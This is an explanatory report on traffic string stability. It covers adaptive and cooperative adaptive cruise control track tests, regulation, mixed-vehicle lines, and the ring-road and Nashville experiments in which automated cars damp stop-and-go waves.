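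This is compatible with Gunter and colleagues' findings, because an unstable line of cars can still damp quick disturbances. A test's result therefore depends on how the lead car brakes and how many cars follow. People also have an advantage over most ACC systems. In Vanderbilt University's *Road test proves adaptive cruise control can add to traffic jam problem*, Dan Work, one of the researchers on the seven-model study, points out that drivers look several vehicles ahead, while the cars' sensors cannot detect anything past the vehicle in front.

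On ZalaZONE's hilly track, followers driven by people used 11 to 17 per cent more energy than the leader, compared with 24 to 29 per cent more for followers on short-gap ACC and 2 to 22 per cent more for those on long-gap ACC. The comparison is limited because the organisers warned the human drivers by radio of trouble ahead. Short-gap ACC appears worse than human driving at these low speeds, but the results are weak evidence about motorway speeds.

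### What a longer gap costs

Long gaps damped disturbances on the flat track in Ciuffo and colleagues' data, a less negative result than their conclusion that the paper "places a gravestone on any hope" of real benefits from current ACC. *OpenACC. An open database of car-following experiments* makes the data from the four European campaigns public. Korbmacher and colleagues also found in these data that short time gaps led to instability and longer ones favoured stability.

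This seems to contradict the American result that all seven models were unstable even at their longest setting. Speed may explain part of the difference. Gunter and colleagues tested at 35 mph and above, where the fitted time gaps at the longest setting were about 2 seconds, while some cars in Hungary left more than 4 seconds at 30 km/h. The two groups also used different tests. Ciuffo and colleagues measured whether a particular slowdown grew along a line of at most ten cars, while Gunter and colleagues calculated whether any disturbance would grow. A line that amplifies only slow waves can pass the first test and fail the second.

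Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control*, combined American and European measurements of 17 models from eight makers. They used periods when the test car and the car ahead both held a steady speed to calculate how many cars an hour a lane would carry at 65 mph if every driver used the same system. With the system in a 2015 electric saloon, a lane would carry 3,593 cars an hour at the shortest gap setting, about 75 per cent more than average human traffic, and 20 per cent less than human traffic at the longest. The lowest figure was 1,323, for a Tesla Model S at its longest setting.

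The high figures assume steady traffic, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely with unstable controllers. At ZalaZONE, short-gap lines began with a flow of about 2,000 vehicles an hour, similar to that of human drivers. After a large slowdown, their flow fell to no more than that of medium-gap lines. Long-gap lines lost almost no flow on the flat track but carried the fewest cars throughout. A medium gap may therefore be the best compromise where slowdowns are common. Another option is to lengthen the gap in only some cars. On the hilly track, setting one or two cars in the middle of a short-gap line to the longest gap reduced lost flow and energy use.

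Li and colleagues found two further side effects. At the shortest setting, a change in traffic conditions could travel backwards along the line at up to 104 km/h, compared with 10 to 20 km/h in human traffic, which gives a human driver further back less time to react. ACC cars may also take up more room in a queue. Cars of one model stopped an average of 9.9 metres apart, measured front to front, compared with about 7 metres for human drivers, which would make a queue about 40 per cent longer.

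### Newer cars and hands-free systems

The cars in most of these tests date from 2015 to 2019. The most relevant newer test is in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024). In November 2023 the team drove three cars with advanced Level 2 systems, including automatic lane changes, for about 3,000 km in Germany. The driver of one car noticed that it never settled at a constant speed behind another vehicle, so the team changed its plan and had it follow a car on cruise control for long stretches. The lead car's speed was steady, but the follower's speed kept swinging by about 0.9 m/s either way in a 27-second cycle.

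This car lacked even local stability, which is easier to achieve than string stability. The swing raised its fuel use by only about 1 per cent, so its owner might never notice. But when the researchers placed the car in the middle of their line, the car behind it failed to damp the swing. They then simulated a line of 20 cars with varied ACC settings and gave the lead car the same swing. Acceleration and braking in the line typically became more than twice as strong, and flow fell by 1.5 per cent. Real systems may ignore such small speed changes, so the simulation could exaggerate the effect.

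No published test appears to have measured string stability in a line of 2024 to 2026 models, or in any line of cars using hands-free systems. Researchers have tested newer systems for other purposes:

- *Energy use.* *On-Road Testing to Characterize Speed-Following Behavior in Production Automated Vehicles* (2024) draws on thousands of hours of driving in one Tesla Model 3, using both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.
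- *Driver interventions.* The American motoring organisation AAA tested 2024 models and found that drivers had to step in three times as often with hands-on systems as with hands-off ones.
- *Attention warnings.* IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, from an American road-safety institute, covers how quickly hands-free and other systems alert a driver who looks away.

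A car could do well in all three kinds of test and still amplify the braking of the car ahead.

### Why makers sell unstable controllers

The evidence points more towards tuning than towards slow engines and brakes as the cause of instability. Electric motors respond faster than petrol engines, and the researchers at ZalaZONE had expected electric cars to do better, but they did not. Results also varied with the gap setting in the same car, which led Ciuffo and colleagues to conclude that instability depends on how a manufacturer programs the system and is not inherent in ACC.

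Carmakers put a smooth ride first, and many buyers also want a short gap, which discourages other drivers from cutting in. Both preferences work against stability. At its shortest gap setting, the saloon in the eight-vehicle test would have needed a $k_2$ of about 1.2, three and a half times its fitted value, to be string stable even without any delay, and this increase would have made the ride less smooth.

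The softer tuning mainly causes problems for people in other cars. If the slowdown in that test had grown by the same percentage at each car, the first follower would have slowed by a little over 7 mph when the leader slowed by 6. A passenger would hardly notice the difference. Six cars further back, the car lost half its speed. The maker of the first follower gains nothing by preventing this, because the people who would benefit are in other cars and may not be its customers.

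The law has not changed this incentive. Regulators treat ACC as a comfort feature that the driver supervises. Ciuffo and colleagues note that manufacturers faced no legal requirements on how ACC affects traffic.

### Whether any rule requires stability

The international ACC standard, ISO 15622, does not appear to require string stability. A time gap within the standard's range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds does not guarantee stability, since ten of the 14 unstable fits by Gunter and colleagues fall within that range. In 2021, Ciuffo and colleagues called for regulations or standards to mandate string stability, and presented this as a new requirement.

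They suggested that manufacturers could meet it by raising the minimum time gap, making the system respond faster, or letting the system react to several vehicles ahead. This last approach, multianticipation, imitates what attentive drivers do in dense traffic. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* presents it as a way to achieve stability without radio links and without reducing road capacity with longer gaps. Checking compliance would be harder, because a system can be stable on a flat track and unstable on a hilly one.

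The first United Nations regulation for automated vehicles, adopted in 2020, did not solve the problem. It covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane at up to 60 km/h without the driver's intervention. Ciuffo and colleagues found that it included no string-stability test, and its minimum time gaps were close to those of the cars they had tested.

A later rule does address the issue. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists an adopted amendment to UN Regulation 171 whose purposes include "ensuring maintaining string stability". The entry's summary gives no test procedure or pass mark. The regulation applies to driver control assistance systems, which GlobalAutoRegs' *DCAS* defines as helping with both speed and steering. It therefore doesn't cover ACC that controls only speed, like most of the systems in the track tests.

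## Lines of cars with different controllers, and what radio links add

In a line of identical cars, each car multiplies the speed swing of the car ahead by the same factor, or gain. Ordinary traffic includes different makes, as did the Swedish and Hungarian track tests, so the gain varies from car to car. If three successive followers have gains of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.1, the last car's swing is 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 1.19, times the leader's.

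*Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) gives the matching definition of stability. A series of vehicles has head-to-tail string stability if speed swings of every frequency shrink between the first vehicle and the last. For $n$ followers, this means that the product of their gains stays below 1 at every frequency $\omega$ above zero:

$$|\Gamma_1(i\omega)| \times |\Gamma_2(i\omega)| \times \dots \times |\Gamma_n(i\omega)| < 1$$

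The multiplication holds for small swings, and for cars that respond only to the car directly ahead.

### One steady car and its followers

The unstable car in the earlier worked example, with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, has a gain of 1.12 for swings with a period of 21 seconds. If a steadier car with a gain of 0.6 at that period is followed by four of these unstable cars, the product of the gains is about 0.95, so the line as a whole damps the swing. With five unstable followers, the product is about 1.07 and the line amplifies the swing.

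A single period can flatter the line, though. In the standard ACC formula, a car with the same coefficients as its followers needs a time gap of about 4.5 seconds to reach a gain of 0.6. The formula then gives its gain at other periods too (the products use unrounded gains):

| Period of the swing | Steady car | Each follower | Line with 3 followers | With 4 | With 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 s | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
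| 30 s | 0.73 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| 60 s | 0.91 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Four followers pass at 21 seconds but fail at 30, so this car can offset only three. To offset three at 90 km/h, it must also stay more than 110 metres behind the car ahead.

*Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2020) uses logarithms for the same count. A designer can add followers until the logarithms of the gains sum to more than zero at some frequency. The number of followers always has a limit. Molnár, Hopka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Virtual Rings on Highways* that if each follower amplifies some frequency, the product of the gains grows without bound as the line gets longer, and no car that responds at all to the traffic ahead can cancel it.

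The order of the cars does not change the product, but it does change how much individual cars' speeds swing. If the leader's speed swings by 1 m/s every 21 seconds and the steady car is in front of its four followers, none of their speeds swings by more than 0.95 m/s. If the steady car is at the back, the speed of the car just ahead of it swings by 1.59 m/s.

No carmaker can therefore certify on its own that a mixed line is stable. The maker of the steady car knows that car's gain but not how many unstable cars will end up behind it, and every lane change alters the mix. Adding an unstable car as the third follower leaves the line stable, but adding another as the fourth makes it unstable.

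### Testing each car or testing the line

Designers can require strong string stability, which every car must meet, or weak string stability, which applies to the line as a whole and lets some cars amplify disturbances that others damp. Monteil and colleagues formalised the weak form for mixed traffic, where designers can't retune the human drivers but an automated car might compensate for them.

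Only the strict standard lets a maker check compliance by testing its own car alone. If no car amplifies disturbances, the product of the cars' amplification factors cannot exceed 1, regardless of their order or number. The whole-line standard requires fewer cars that don't amplify disturbances, but someone has to know how the other cars behave.

Bahavarnia and Taha (2026), in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to reduce the number of automated cars further. They compared two tests of the whole line on a simulated ring road. The stricter test limits the product of the gains at every frequency. The looser test requires only that no disturbance on that particular ring grow over time. A disturbance on a ring travels round and returns to the car that started it, so only certain waves fit, and the looser test does not need to cover the frequencies in between.

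The most striking example is a ring with 12 human drivers whose responses differ by up to 5 per cent from a common baseline. Passing the demanding test took three automated cars, or 3 in 15, while passing the looser one took only 1 in 13. (Three is a safe estimate, because the exact minimum was too hard to compute.) Under the looser test, position deviations were about 28 per cent larger. The margin for error, measured as the smallest change to the model that would make the traffic unstable again, was 92 per cent smaller. A driver who follows a little differently from the model could be enough to exceed it.

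The reduction was much smaller in the other two examples, which each had 24 human drivers. The number of automated cars fell from five to four in one and from six to five in the other. The ring with 12 drivers was only slightly unstable to begin with.

On a straight road, any line of cars passes the looser test if each car settles behind a steady leader, even if a slowdown grows fourfold on its way to the back. The test is therefore a poor guide for motorways, where the size of the swing at the last car matters. Bahavarnia and Taha also gave all their automated cars the same controller. They left mixed designs for future work because mixing makes both the stability analysis and the search for good settings harder.

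### What a radio message changes

Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) makes it easier for each car to meet the strict standard. Milanés, Shladover and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations*, describe a version that they built into four Infiniti M56 saloons. It works as follows:

1. Each car's controller chooses a target speed, and the factory-fitted lower layer turns this into throttle and braking.
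2. A radio broadcasts data that include the target speed, the measured speed and acceleration, the distance to the car ahead and the current time gap.
3. The receiving car uses satellite positioning to work out where each sender is in the line.
4. It takes the target speed of the car directly ahead as the starting point for its own. It then corrects for any error in the gap, which it measures with a laser sensor, and makes a smaller correction based on its position relative to the first car in the line.

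The follower can therefore start to respond before the car ahead has changed speed.

Other versions send the acceleration of the car ahead, and the effect of this is easy to calculate. Add a term $k_a\,a_{\text{ahead}}$ to the standard ACC formula, where $a_{\text{ahead}}$ is the acceleration received by radio and $k_a$ is the share of it that the follower copies. For $k_a$ between 0 and 1, the same steps as before give the condition for string stability:

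$$k_1 T^2 + 2k_2 T \;\ge\; 2\,(1 - k_a)$$

Without radio, $k_a$ is zero and the right side is 2. If the follower copies half the acceleration, the right side falls to 1. In the worked example, with both coefficients at 0.2 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the left side is 1.05, so adding the radio term makes it stable with no other change. If the follower copies 85 per cent, even a gap of 0.6 seconds is long enough for stability.

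Delays also limit how short the time gap between cars can be. Without radio, the gap has to exceed twice the longest delay in the engine and brakes. Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, collect several results for cars that receive data only from the car ahead. In one, the minimum gap equals a single such delay if the follower copies the acceleration of the car ahead in full. In another, the minimum is the car's delay plus the delay of the radio link. With half a second for the engine and brakes and a tenth for the radio, this second result would lower the minimum from 1 second to 0.6.

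Radio can also carry data forwards from the cars behind. In a simulation by Molnár and colleagues, an automated car slows less sharply because it also responds to a connected human-driven car ten places back. Simple multiplication no longer works for this line. Let $F$ be the automated car's response to the car ahead, $B$ its response to the connected car behind, and $H$ the combined response of the human drivers from the automated car back to the connected one. The response of the whole line is then

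$$G = \frac{F H}{1 - B H}$$

The drivers' behaviour is now in the denominator as well, so a badly judged $B$ can stop the line from settling at all. A maker using this kind of link needs to know how the cars behind behave before choosing the settings.

### Tests with real cars

The Berkeley demonstration in which gentle braking of 0.1 g grew to 0.3 g was the ACC part of a comparison between ACC and CACC. Milanés and colleagues drove the four Infinitis on a public motorway, and the first car changed speed between 25.5 and 29.5 m/s at four increasingly sharp rates. With the factory ACC set to its shortest gap, 1.1 seconds, the last car responded almost 15 seconds late and was still accelerating while the first one braked. The last car braked less hard than the first under CACC, even at a gap of 0.6 seconds.

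Engineers had taken string stability seriously when designing the ACC system used for comparison, and the researchers considered it more stable than some of its competitors.

Milanés and Shladover (2014) fitted formulas to the recorded speeds in a companion paper, *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*. For a speed swing with a period of 21 seconds, the formulas imply that the fourth car's swing is about 1.8 times the first car's under ACC and 0.8 times under CACC. They also ran one of the cars on the Intelligent Driver Model, which several of the early optimistic simulations had used for ACC. The model responded more slowly than the factory system, and the gap drifted between 38 and 53 metres.

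Milanés and Shladover then used their fitted models to simulate a mixed line. Two ACC cars followed the leader and amplified its speed changes, and the seven CACC cars behind them reduced them, as multiplying the cars' gains predicts. But the simulated cars were based on measurements of four real cars of the same model. The test also involved mild speed changes and almost no lost messages.

At the 2011 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge in the Netherlands, nine cars from different European research institutions, with separately built controllers using a variety of control methods, tried to form a two-lane CACC platoon. Unlike competing carmakers, the teams had come to drive together. According to Milanés and colleagues, the event exposed some of the main problems to solve before production, including the reliability of the communication systems.

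Massow and colleagues tested a different kind of variety by retrofitting production cars that had combustion and hybrid drives. They wanted to get more cars through a busy junction on each green light by keeping the queue from spreading out as it set off. The cars stayed less than 3 metres apart, with spacing errors under 20 centimetres while pulling away. An earlier version of the controller had worked in simulation but made errors of up to 2 metres on real cars.

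Massow and colleagues' system holds a constant distance between cars, which plain ACC can never do stably. With radio, a car that copied the acceleration ahead perfectly and instantly would have a gain of exactly 1, and any delay can push it higher. The researchers accept that disturbances will grow, so they limit the length of each line. Each car adds one to the count it receives from the car ahead and passes the result back. A car whose count exceeds the limit switches to a time gap and starts a new group. The cars have different engines, but the same team wrote all their controllers. The experiment therefore shows that one design can cope with varied vehicles, but it does not test what happens when makers bring their own designs.

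### Lost messages, unlike messages and cut-ins

If messages stop arriving, a CACC car becomes an ACC car, and its gap may be much too short for ACC. One example is the follower that copies 85 per cent of the acceleration ahead at a gap of 0.6 seconds. Without the radio term, its gain peaks at about 1.6, for swings with a period of 16 seconds. Three such cars in a row would amplify a swing of that period more than fourfold.

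Lengthening the gap is the obvious remedy, but it also disturbs traffic. Going from 0.6 to 1.1 seconds at 90 km/h adds 12.5 metres to each gap. If a whole line loses its radio link at once, the tenth follower has to drop back 125 metres relative to the leader. When Milanés and colleagues had a driver change the setting this way in a two-car test, the follower slowed noticeably. They did not study how lost messages affect string stability, and there seems to be no published road test of a line of CACC cars falling back to ACC.

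Massow and colleagues limit the risk by having each car use messages only from the car directly ahead. Messages from further away get lost more often, and a car that depends on several senders at once has more ways to fail. Ignoring the other cars' messages may sacrifice little performance, since Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Gong and others in which a link to the car directly ahead was enough for a substantial improvement over ACC.

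Cars of different makes may also send different data. The Infinitis rely on the target speed of the car ahead and on data from the first car in the line. A car that broadcasts only its own measured acceleration would not provide the data they need. Segata and colleagues' simulation needed an agreed rule to handle a similar mismatch.

Errors can occur even when cars share a format. If a car is designed to copy 90 per cent of the acceleration of the car ahead, but the figure it receives is 20 per cent too high, it copies 108 per cent, and its gain exceeds 1 for quick changes of speed. Korbmacher and colleagues also mention a 2023 controller whose stability depends on synchronised clocks in all the cars.

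A car can follow more closely if it has a model of how the engine and brakes of the car ahead respond, but this information is commercially sensitive. Massow and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each car a detailed model of only its own drive, so no maker has to reveal anything to another.

Cut-ins interrupt the link without any technical fault. Milanés and colleagues had a car without CACC cut in between two CACC cars set to a gap of 1.1 seconds, which left the follower with a gap of 0.42 seconds. The follower braked within the range the researchers considered comfortable, restored the gap within a few seconds, and closed up again when the other car left. They report that the manoeuvre also worked with four CACC cars.

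While the intruder is there, the follower gets no data from the car directly ahead. Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning*, simulated cars that can instead use data from a connected car one place further ahead. The follower must first identify which car is sending the data. Satellite positioning in ordinary devices can be wrong by 1 to 4 metres, enough to confuse the car ahead with one in the next lane. Their system compares the position in each message with the distance and speed measured by the follower's own radar, and accepts a sender only after several matches in a row. A stricter check makes fewer mistakes but takes longer, and the follower has to use plain ACC until it is complete.

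### How many cars have these links

CACC was still rare in the latest published assessments. Korbmacher and colleagues described its adoption in 2025 as "limited in practice" and its near future as uncertain, because wide use would require changes to infrastructure and regulations. Nobody appears to have published a count of the cars using it in 2026. Also in 2026, Massow and colleagues argued for retrofits because the benefit at junctions depends on a high share of cars being equipped, and the share in existing fleets is too low.

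In a field trial reported in *Cooperative adaptive cruise control and intelligent traffic signal interaction* (Calvert and van Arem, 2020), CACC cars in real traffic on a suburban main road could keep shorter time gaps than human drivers.

Early buyers, however, benefit little. If one car in ten has a compatible radio and the cars mix at random, a connected car has another directly ahead only 10 per cent of the time. If it can link to either of the two cars ahead, the chance of finding a partner rises to 19 per cent. In Mu and colleagues' simulations, that ability increased platoon formation by up to 24 per cent and cut fuel use by 7 per cent.

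## Whether a few automated cars can steady human traffic

Radio links help only when many cars have them. A few cars that drive unusually steadily might help sooner, because they could smooth the traffic behind them without any change to the other cars.

### How one car absorbs a wave

Suppose the car ahead alternates between 10 m/s for 20 seconds and 5 m/s for 20 seconds. An ordinary follower copies these changes and may exaggerate them. A follower that holds the average speed, 7.5 m/s, covers the same distance in each 40-second cycle. Its gap grows by 50 metres while the car ahead is fast and shrinks by 50 metres while it is slow. Because the follower's speed stays constant, its gain for this wave is zero, and the driver behind has nothing to react to.

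The automated car has to choose the right speed, because going slightly too fast closes the gap ahead and forces it to brake, which starts a new wave, while going too slowly holds up everybody behind it. The method also needs a large gap. If the car ahead switches between 20 and 10 m/s every minute, the gap has to vary by 300 metres. Practical controllers therefore limit the gap and let the car's speed vary somewhat with the traffic.

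### One car on a ring

Stern and colleagues tested the idea on a 260-metre version of Sugiyama's ring, with 21 or 22 vehicles. One was the University of Arizona's self-driving test car. University employees drove the others, which were a mix of saloons, minivans, pickups and other large vehicles. The researchers told the drivers to concentrate on catching up with the vehicle ahead whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth out the waves. This instruction probably made waves more likely than they would have been with relaxed driving.

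In each of three runs, everyone drove normally until a wave appeared. The test car then began to drive steadily:

- In run A, its program held a speed that the researchers set from outside and changed several times.
- In run B, a trained driver did the same job using the speedometer. An observer worked out the average speed of the previous lap and told the driver what to aim for.
- In run C, a different program estimated the average speed for itself from the car's own last 38 seconds of driving, about one lap. It went up to 1 m/s faster when the gap was large.

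The paper compares the first period with a wave to the best period under control:

| Run | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per vehicle per km) | Throughput (vehicles an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, program with a set speed | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B, trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
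| C, program that estimates the speed | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

Run A's figures are the most impressive, with 43 per cent less fuel and 14 per cent more throughput, but they come from the best 55 seconds. Over the whole time the program was in control, fuel use fell by about a third on average and throughput rose by about 5 per cent. After control passed back to the driver, the wave returned, yet throughput for the rest of the run averaged 2,133 vehicles an hour, higher than in any controlled period, presumably because the calmed traffic took a while to deteriorate.

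Run B gives a cleaner comparison because the traffic returned to its original state. Fuel use was 21.8 litres per 100 km before the driver began smoothing the traffic and 21.6 after the driver stopped. This run shows that the benefit comes from driving steadily and doesn't require automation.

A small error in the chosen speed could bring the wave back. In run A, 7.5 m/s matched the traffic almost exactly. When the researchers raised the setting to 8 m/s, the test car caught up with the car ahead and the wave returned. Lowering the setting to 7.5 m/s calmed the traffic again. In run C, which had no outside help, a second wave formed while the program was in control, which it also damped. Throughput in run C was lower under control than during the wave, and well below the 2,160 vehicles an hour recorded before any wave appeared.

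A ring also makes the job easier because the last human driver is directly in front of the test car. Any disturbance that the humans amplify soon reaches the test car, which can absorb it again. On a motorway, the traffic behind the car doesn't circle back in front of it. Molnár and colleagues point out that a car responding only to the traffic ahead influences the traffic behind it but gets no feedback about the result.

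### A hundred cars in Nashville

In November 2022 CIRCLES, a consortium led by several American universities, tested the idea on Interstate 24, a busy motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system controlled 100 cars in the morning rush hour. The cars were Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. A driver steered each car while added hardware controlled its speed. The paper's co-authors included employees of General Motors, Nissan and Toyota.

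The control system had two levels. A program on a server, the Speed Planner, recommended a speed for each part of the road. It used data from INRIX, a traffic information company, which gave one average speed for all lanes on each half-mile stretch. These figures were about three minutes old, and in that time a wave moving backwards at 15 km/h travels 750 metres. The planner therefore combined them with reports that the test cars sent every second to estimate where the waves were now. It then smoothed the speeds along the road, so that cars would get a lower recommendation before they reached a jam. Another module, trained with reinforcement learning (RL), was meant to spread dense traffic more evenly.

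The controller in each car combined the recommendation with data from the car's own sensors. It could directly command the RAV4s to accelerate or brake. In the other two models, it could only change the speed and gap settings of the factory ACC, much as a driver would.

To choose the software for the ACC-based cars, the team simulated two versions of the planner with 12 versions of the car controller. They looked for a pair that saved fuel when there were waves, increased throughput at bottlenecks and did no harm in free-flowing traffic. They chose a pair that used an RL controller in the car and the RL module in the planner.

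### Training a controller to save other drivers' fuel

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) explains how the consortium trained controllers of this kind. The paper's controller sets the car's acceleration directly, unlike the one for the ACC-based cars.

In the simulation, a lead car replays one of the researchers' recordings of people driving on Interstate 24, the automated car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the automated car. The simulated drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings that amplify waves at speeds below 18 m/s (65 km/h). The automated car receives its own speed, the gap to the car ahead, that car's speed, and the planner's recommended speeds for its position and for points up to a kilometre further on. Training used short pieces of four recordings with different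 wave patterns.

The reward at each moment is

$$r = -\frac{0.06}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}E_i \;-\; 0.02\,a^2 \;-\; 0.6\,P \;-\; 0.005\,\frac{h}{v}$$

Here $E_i$ is the rate at which car $i$ burns fuel, counting from the automated car, and $a$ is the automated car's acceleration. $P$ is 1 if the automated car's gap is outside the permitted range and 0 otherwise. The last term is a small penalty on the time gap, which is the gap $h$ divided by the speed $v$. It applies except when the gap is very short or the speed is very low. Without the penalties on the gap, the policy could score well by staying far behind the car ahead or stopping.

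Fixed rules override the policy in two cases. The car brakes hard if, based on a slight overestimate of its own speed, it could reach the car ahead within six seconds. It accelerates if the gap is longer than both 120 metres and the distance it travels in six seconds.

The researchers tested the result on six other recordings, each with 200 simulated vehicles. The table gives the increase in miles per gallon for all of them together, compared with human drivers only:

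| Recording | 4% automated, no lane changes | 4%, with lane changes | 10%, no lane changes | 10%, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly free-flowing | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Many stop-and-go waves | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |
| Average of all six | 11.1% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 13.8% |

The 15.4 per cent increase in miles per gallon means burning about 13 per cent less fuel, though the paper describes it as a cut of over 15 per cent in energy use. Throughput in the same test fell by 5 per cent because the automated cars left larger gaps.

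These savings also depend on how the simulated humans drive. The researchers chose settings that make waves grow, which is realistic for dense traffic, but real drivers vary in how strongly they overreact, and this affects how much fuel a steady car can save.

### One car and one wave

The clearest measurement from Nashville concerns a single RAV4. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, studied its effect on one wave during the rush hour of 16 November. Its controller was an explicit formula with no RL. At each moment it calculated three accelerations and used the lowest:

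1. one that would keep the car safe even if the car ahead braked as hard as it could;
2. one that would bring the car towards its target speed;
3. one that anticipated the movements of the car ahead and braked as gently as safety allowed.

The target speed came from the planner or, if no planner data were available, from the recent average speed of the car ahead.

Along 4.2 miles of road, 276 cameras on tall roadside poles recorded the surrounding traffic. The researchers compared vehicles up to 1,400 metres in front of the RAV4 with those up to 400 metres behind it in the same lane. Speed variance was 19.6 m²/s² in front and 9.4 m²/s² behind, or 52 per cent lower. Variance is a squared measure, so the typical deviation from the average speed differed by less, at about 4.4 m/s in front and 3.1 m/s behind.

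For part of the wave, the RAV4 kept a steady speed while the cars ahead stopped and started, and the drivers behind it were steady too. It then caught up with the slowest part of the jam and had to slow down, but even there, speed varied less behind it than in front.

The effect faded with distance. Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car. The comparison with the 1,400 metres in front changes as follows when it includes more of the traffic behind:

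| Traffic included behind the car | Speed variance compared with the traffic in front |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

String stability theory predicts this, because the drivers behind the steady car still amplify small disturbances.

During the road test, the front sensor lost the car ahead several times, which can happen on bends and hills or when the gap exceeds the sensor's range. If the controller kept using the last measured speed of the car ahead, it could underestimate the speed of the traffic. The RAV4 would then drive too slowly, and the gap would stay too long for the sensor to find the car ahead again. To prevent this, the team had the controller gradually increase its estimate of the gap while the signal was missing, so that the RAV4 would speed up and close the distance.

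### What the hundred cars did together

Published accounts of the test are more cautious about the whole fleet. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) says only that preliminary analyses "suggest a measurable impact on highway traffic". *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) covers simulation and deployment, and discusses the RL controller's benefits for smoothing traffic.

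In simulations, by contrast, fuel savings were about 15 per cent. A member of the team told INFORMS (2023) that they had designed algorithms whose simulated savings averaged more than 15 per cent, and that they hoped the field test would reproduce those savings. The project aimed to improve the energy efficiency of motorway traffic by at least 10 per cent, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025).

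Any fuel result from Interstate 24 would be partly calculated, because the cameras there record only how vehicles move. The consortium uses formulas to convert speed, acceleration and slope into fuel use. On the ring, Stern and colleagues read fuel use from a device plugged into each vehicle. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* acknowledges that estimates of energy savings depend heavily on the accuracy of the formulas. Lee and colleagues report that, on level roads, the formulas agree to within 4 per cent with the vehicle simulation software from which the team derived them.

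### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Hayat and colleagues could not observe the same rush hour without the RAV4, so they compared the vehicles in front of it with those behind it. But these were different drivers who met the wave at different places and times, and the wave might have weakened there anyway. As a check, the researchers looked at the leftmost lane, which had no automated cars, and found that the wave continued through the whole area. This makes it less likely that the wave faded naturally, although the leftmost lane may also carry faster traffic and fewer lorries. Some of the other 99 cars may have influenced the traffic as well.

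Part of the steady driving may also have been manual. The controller could not start below 20 mph and sometimes switched off after a close cut-in or heavy braking ahead. If traffic was then too slow to restart it, the driver tried to follow its commands by hand, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat. Run B on the ring suggests that a person driving this way can steady traffic, but the manual driving makes the result a less direct test of the automation.

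Lane changes are harder to deal with. Stern and colleagues expected them to be the central problem on motorways, because other drivers tend to move into a large gap, and each lane change can start a new wave. Cut-ins also use up the space the steady car needs. In Lichtlé and colleagues' simulation, lane changes cut the gain on the recording with the most waves by about a quarter at 4 per cent automation and by more than a third at 10 per cent. That simulation has only one lane. Vehicles appear in gaps and disappear with probabilities based on Interstate 24 data, so the results leave out any disturbance in the lanes they come from or go to.

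The fleet also added traffic. Under the original plan, all 100 cars would have driven the same loop in about 34 minutes, adding 176 cars an hour at each set of traffic lights on the route. At one of these, only 355 vehicles an hour normally made the same turn. Ameli and colleagues report that the team expected a long queue, so it split the cars between two overlapping routes. The test cars still added to normal traffic, so a comparison with an ordinary morning would combine the effects of smoother driving and more vehicles. The team could also change the controllers between days, using data less than 24 hours old. This is useful for development but makes it harder to treat the days as repeats of one experiment.

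A stronger test would keep the same cars circulating and switch their smoothing on and off at random times. The difference between the two conditions would measure the effect of the smoothing alone, and repeating the test over many waves would show how much that effect varies.

### Whether a few per cent is enough

Stern and colleagues concluded from the ring-road experiment that controlling less than 5 per cent of vehicles could be enough to control the flow of traffic, long before most cars are automated. Temple University, announcing the Nashville test in *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), said that one car could influence up to 20 around it. The simulated gains with 4 per cent of vehicles controlled are consistent with these claims.

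The 600-metre limit gives a rough check on these figures. If dense traffic has one vehicle every 25 metres in each lane, 600 metres contain 24 vehicles, so about one vehicle in 25, or 4 per cent, would have to be controlled to keep a whole lane within reach of a controlled car. This agrees well with the optimistic estimate, but it assumes that the controlled cars are evenly spaced and that the one measured wave was typical. If they were spaced randomly, some stretches would have several controlled cars and others none.

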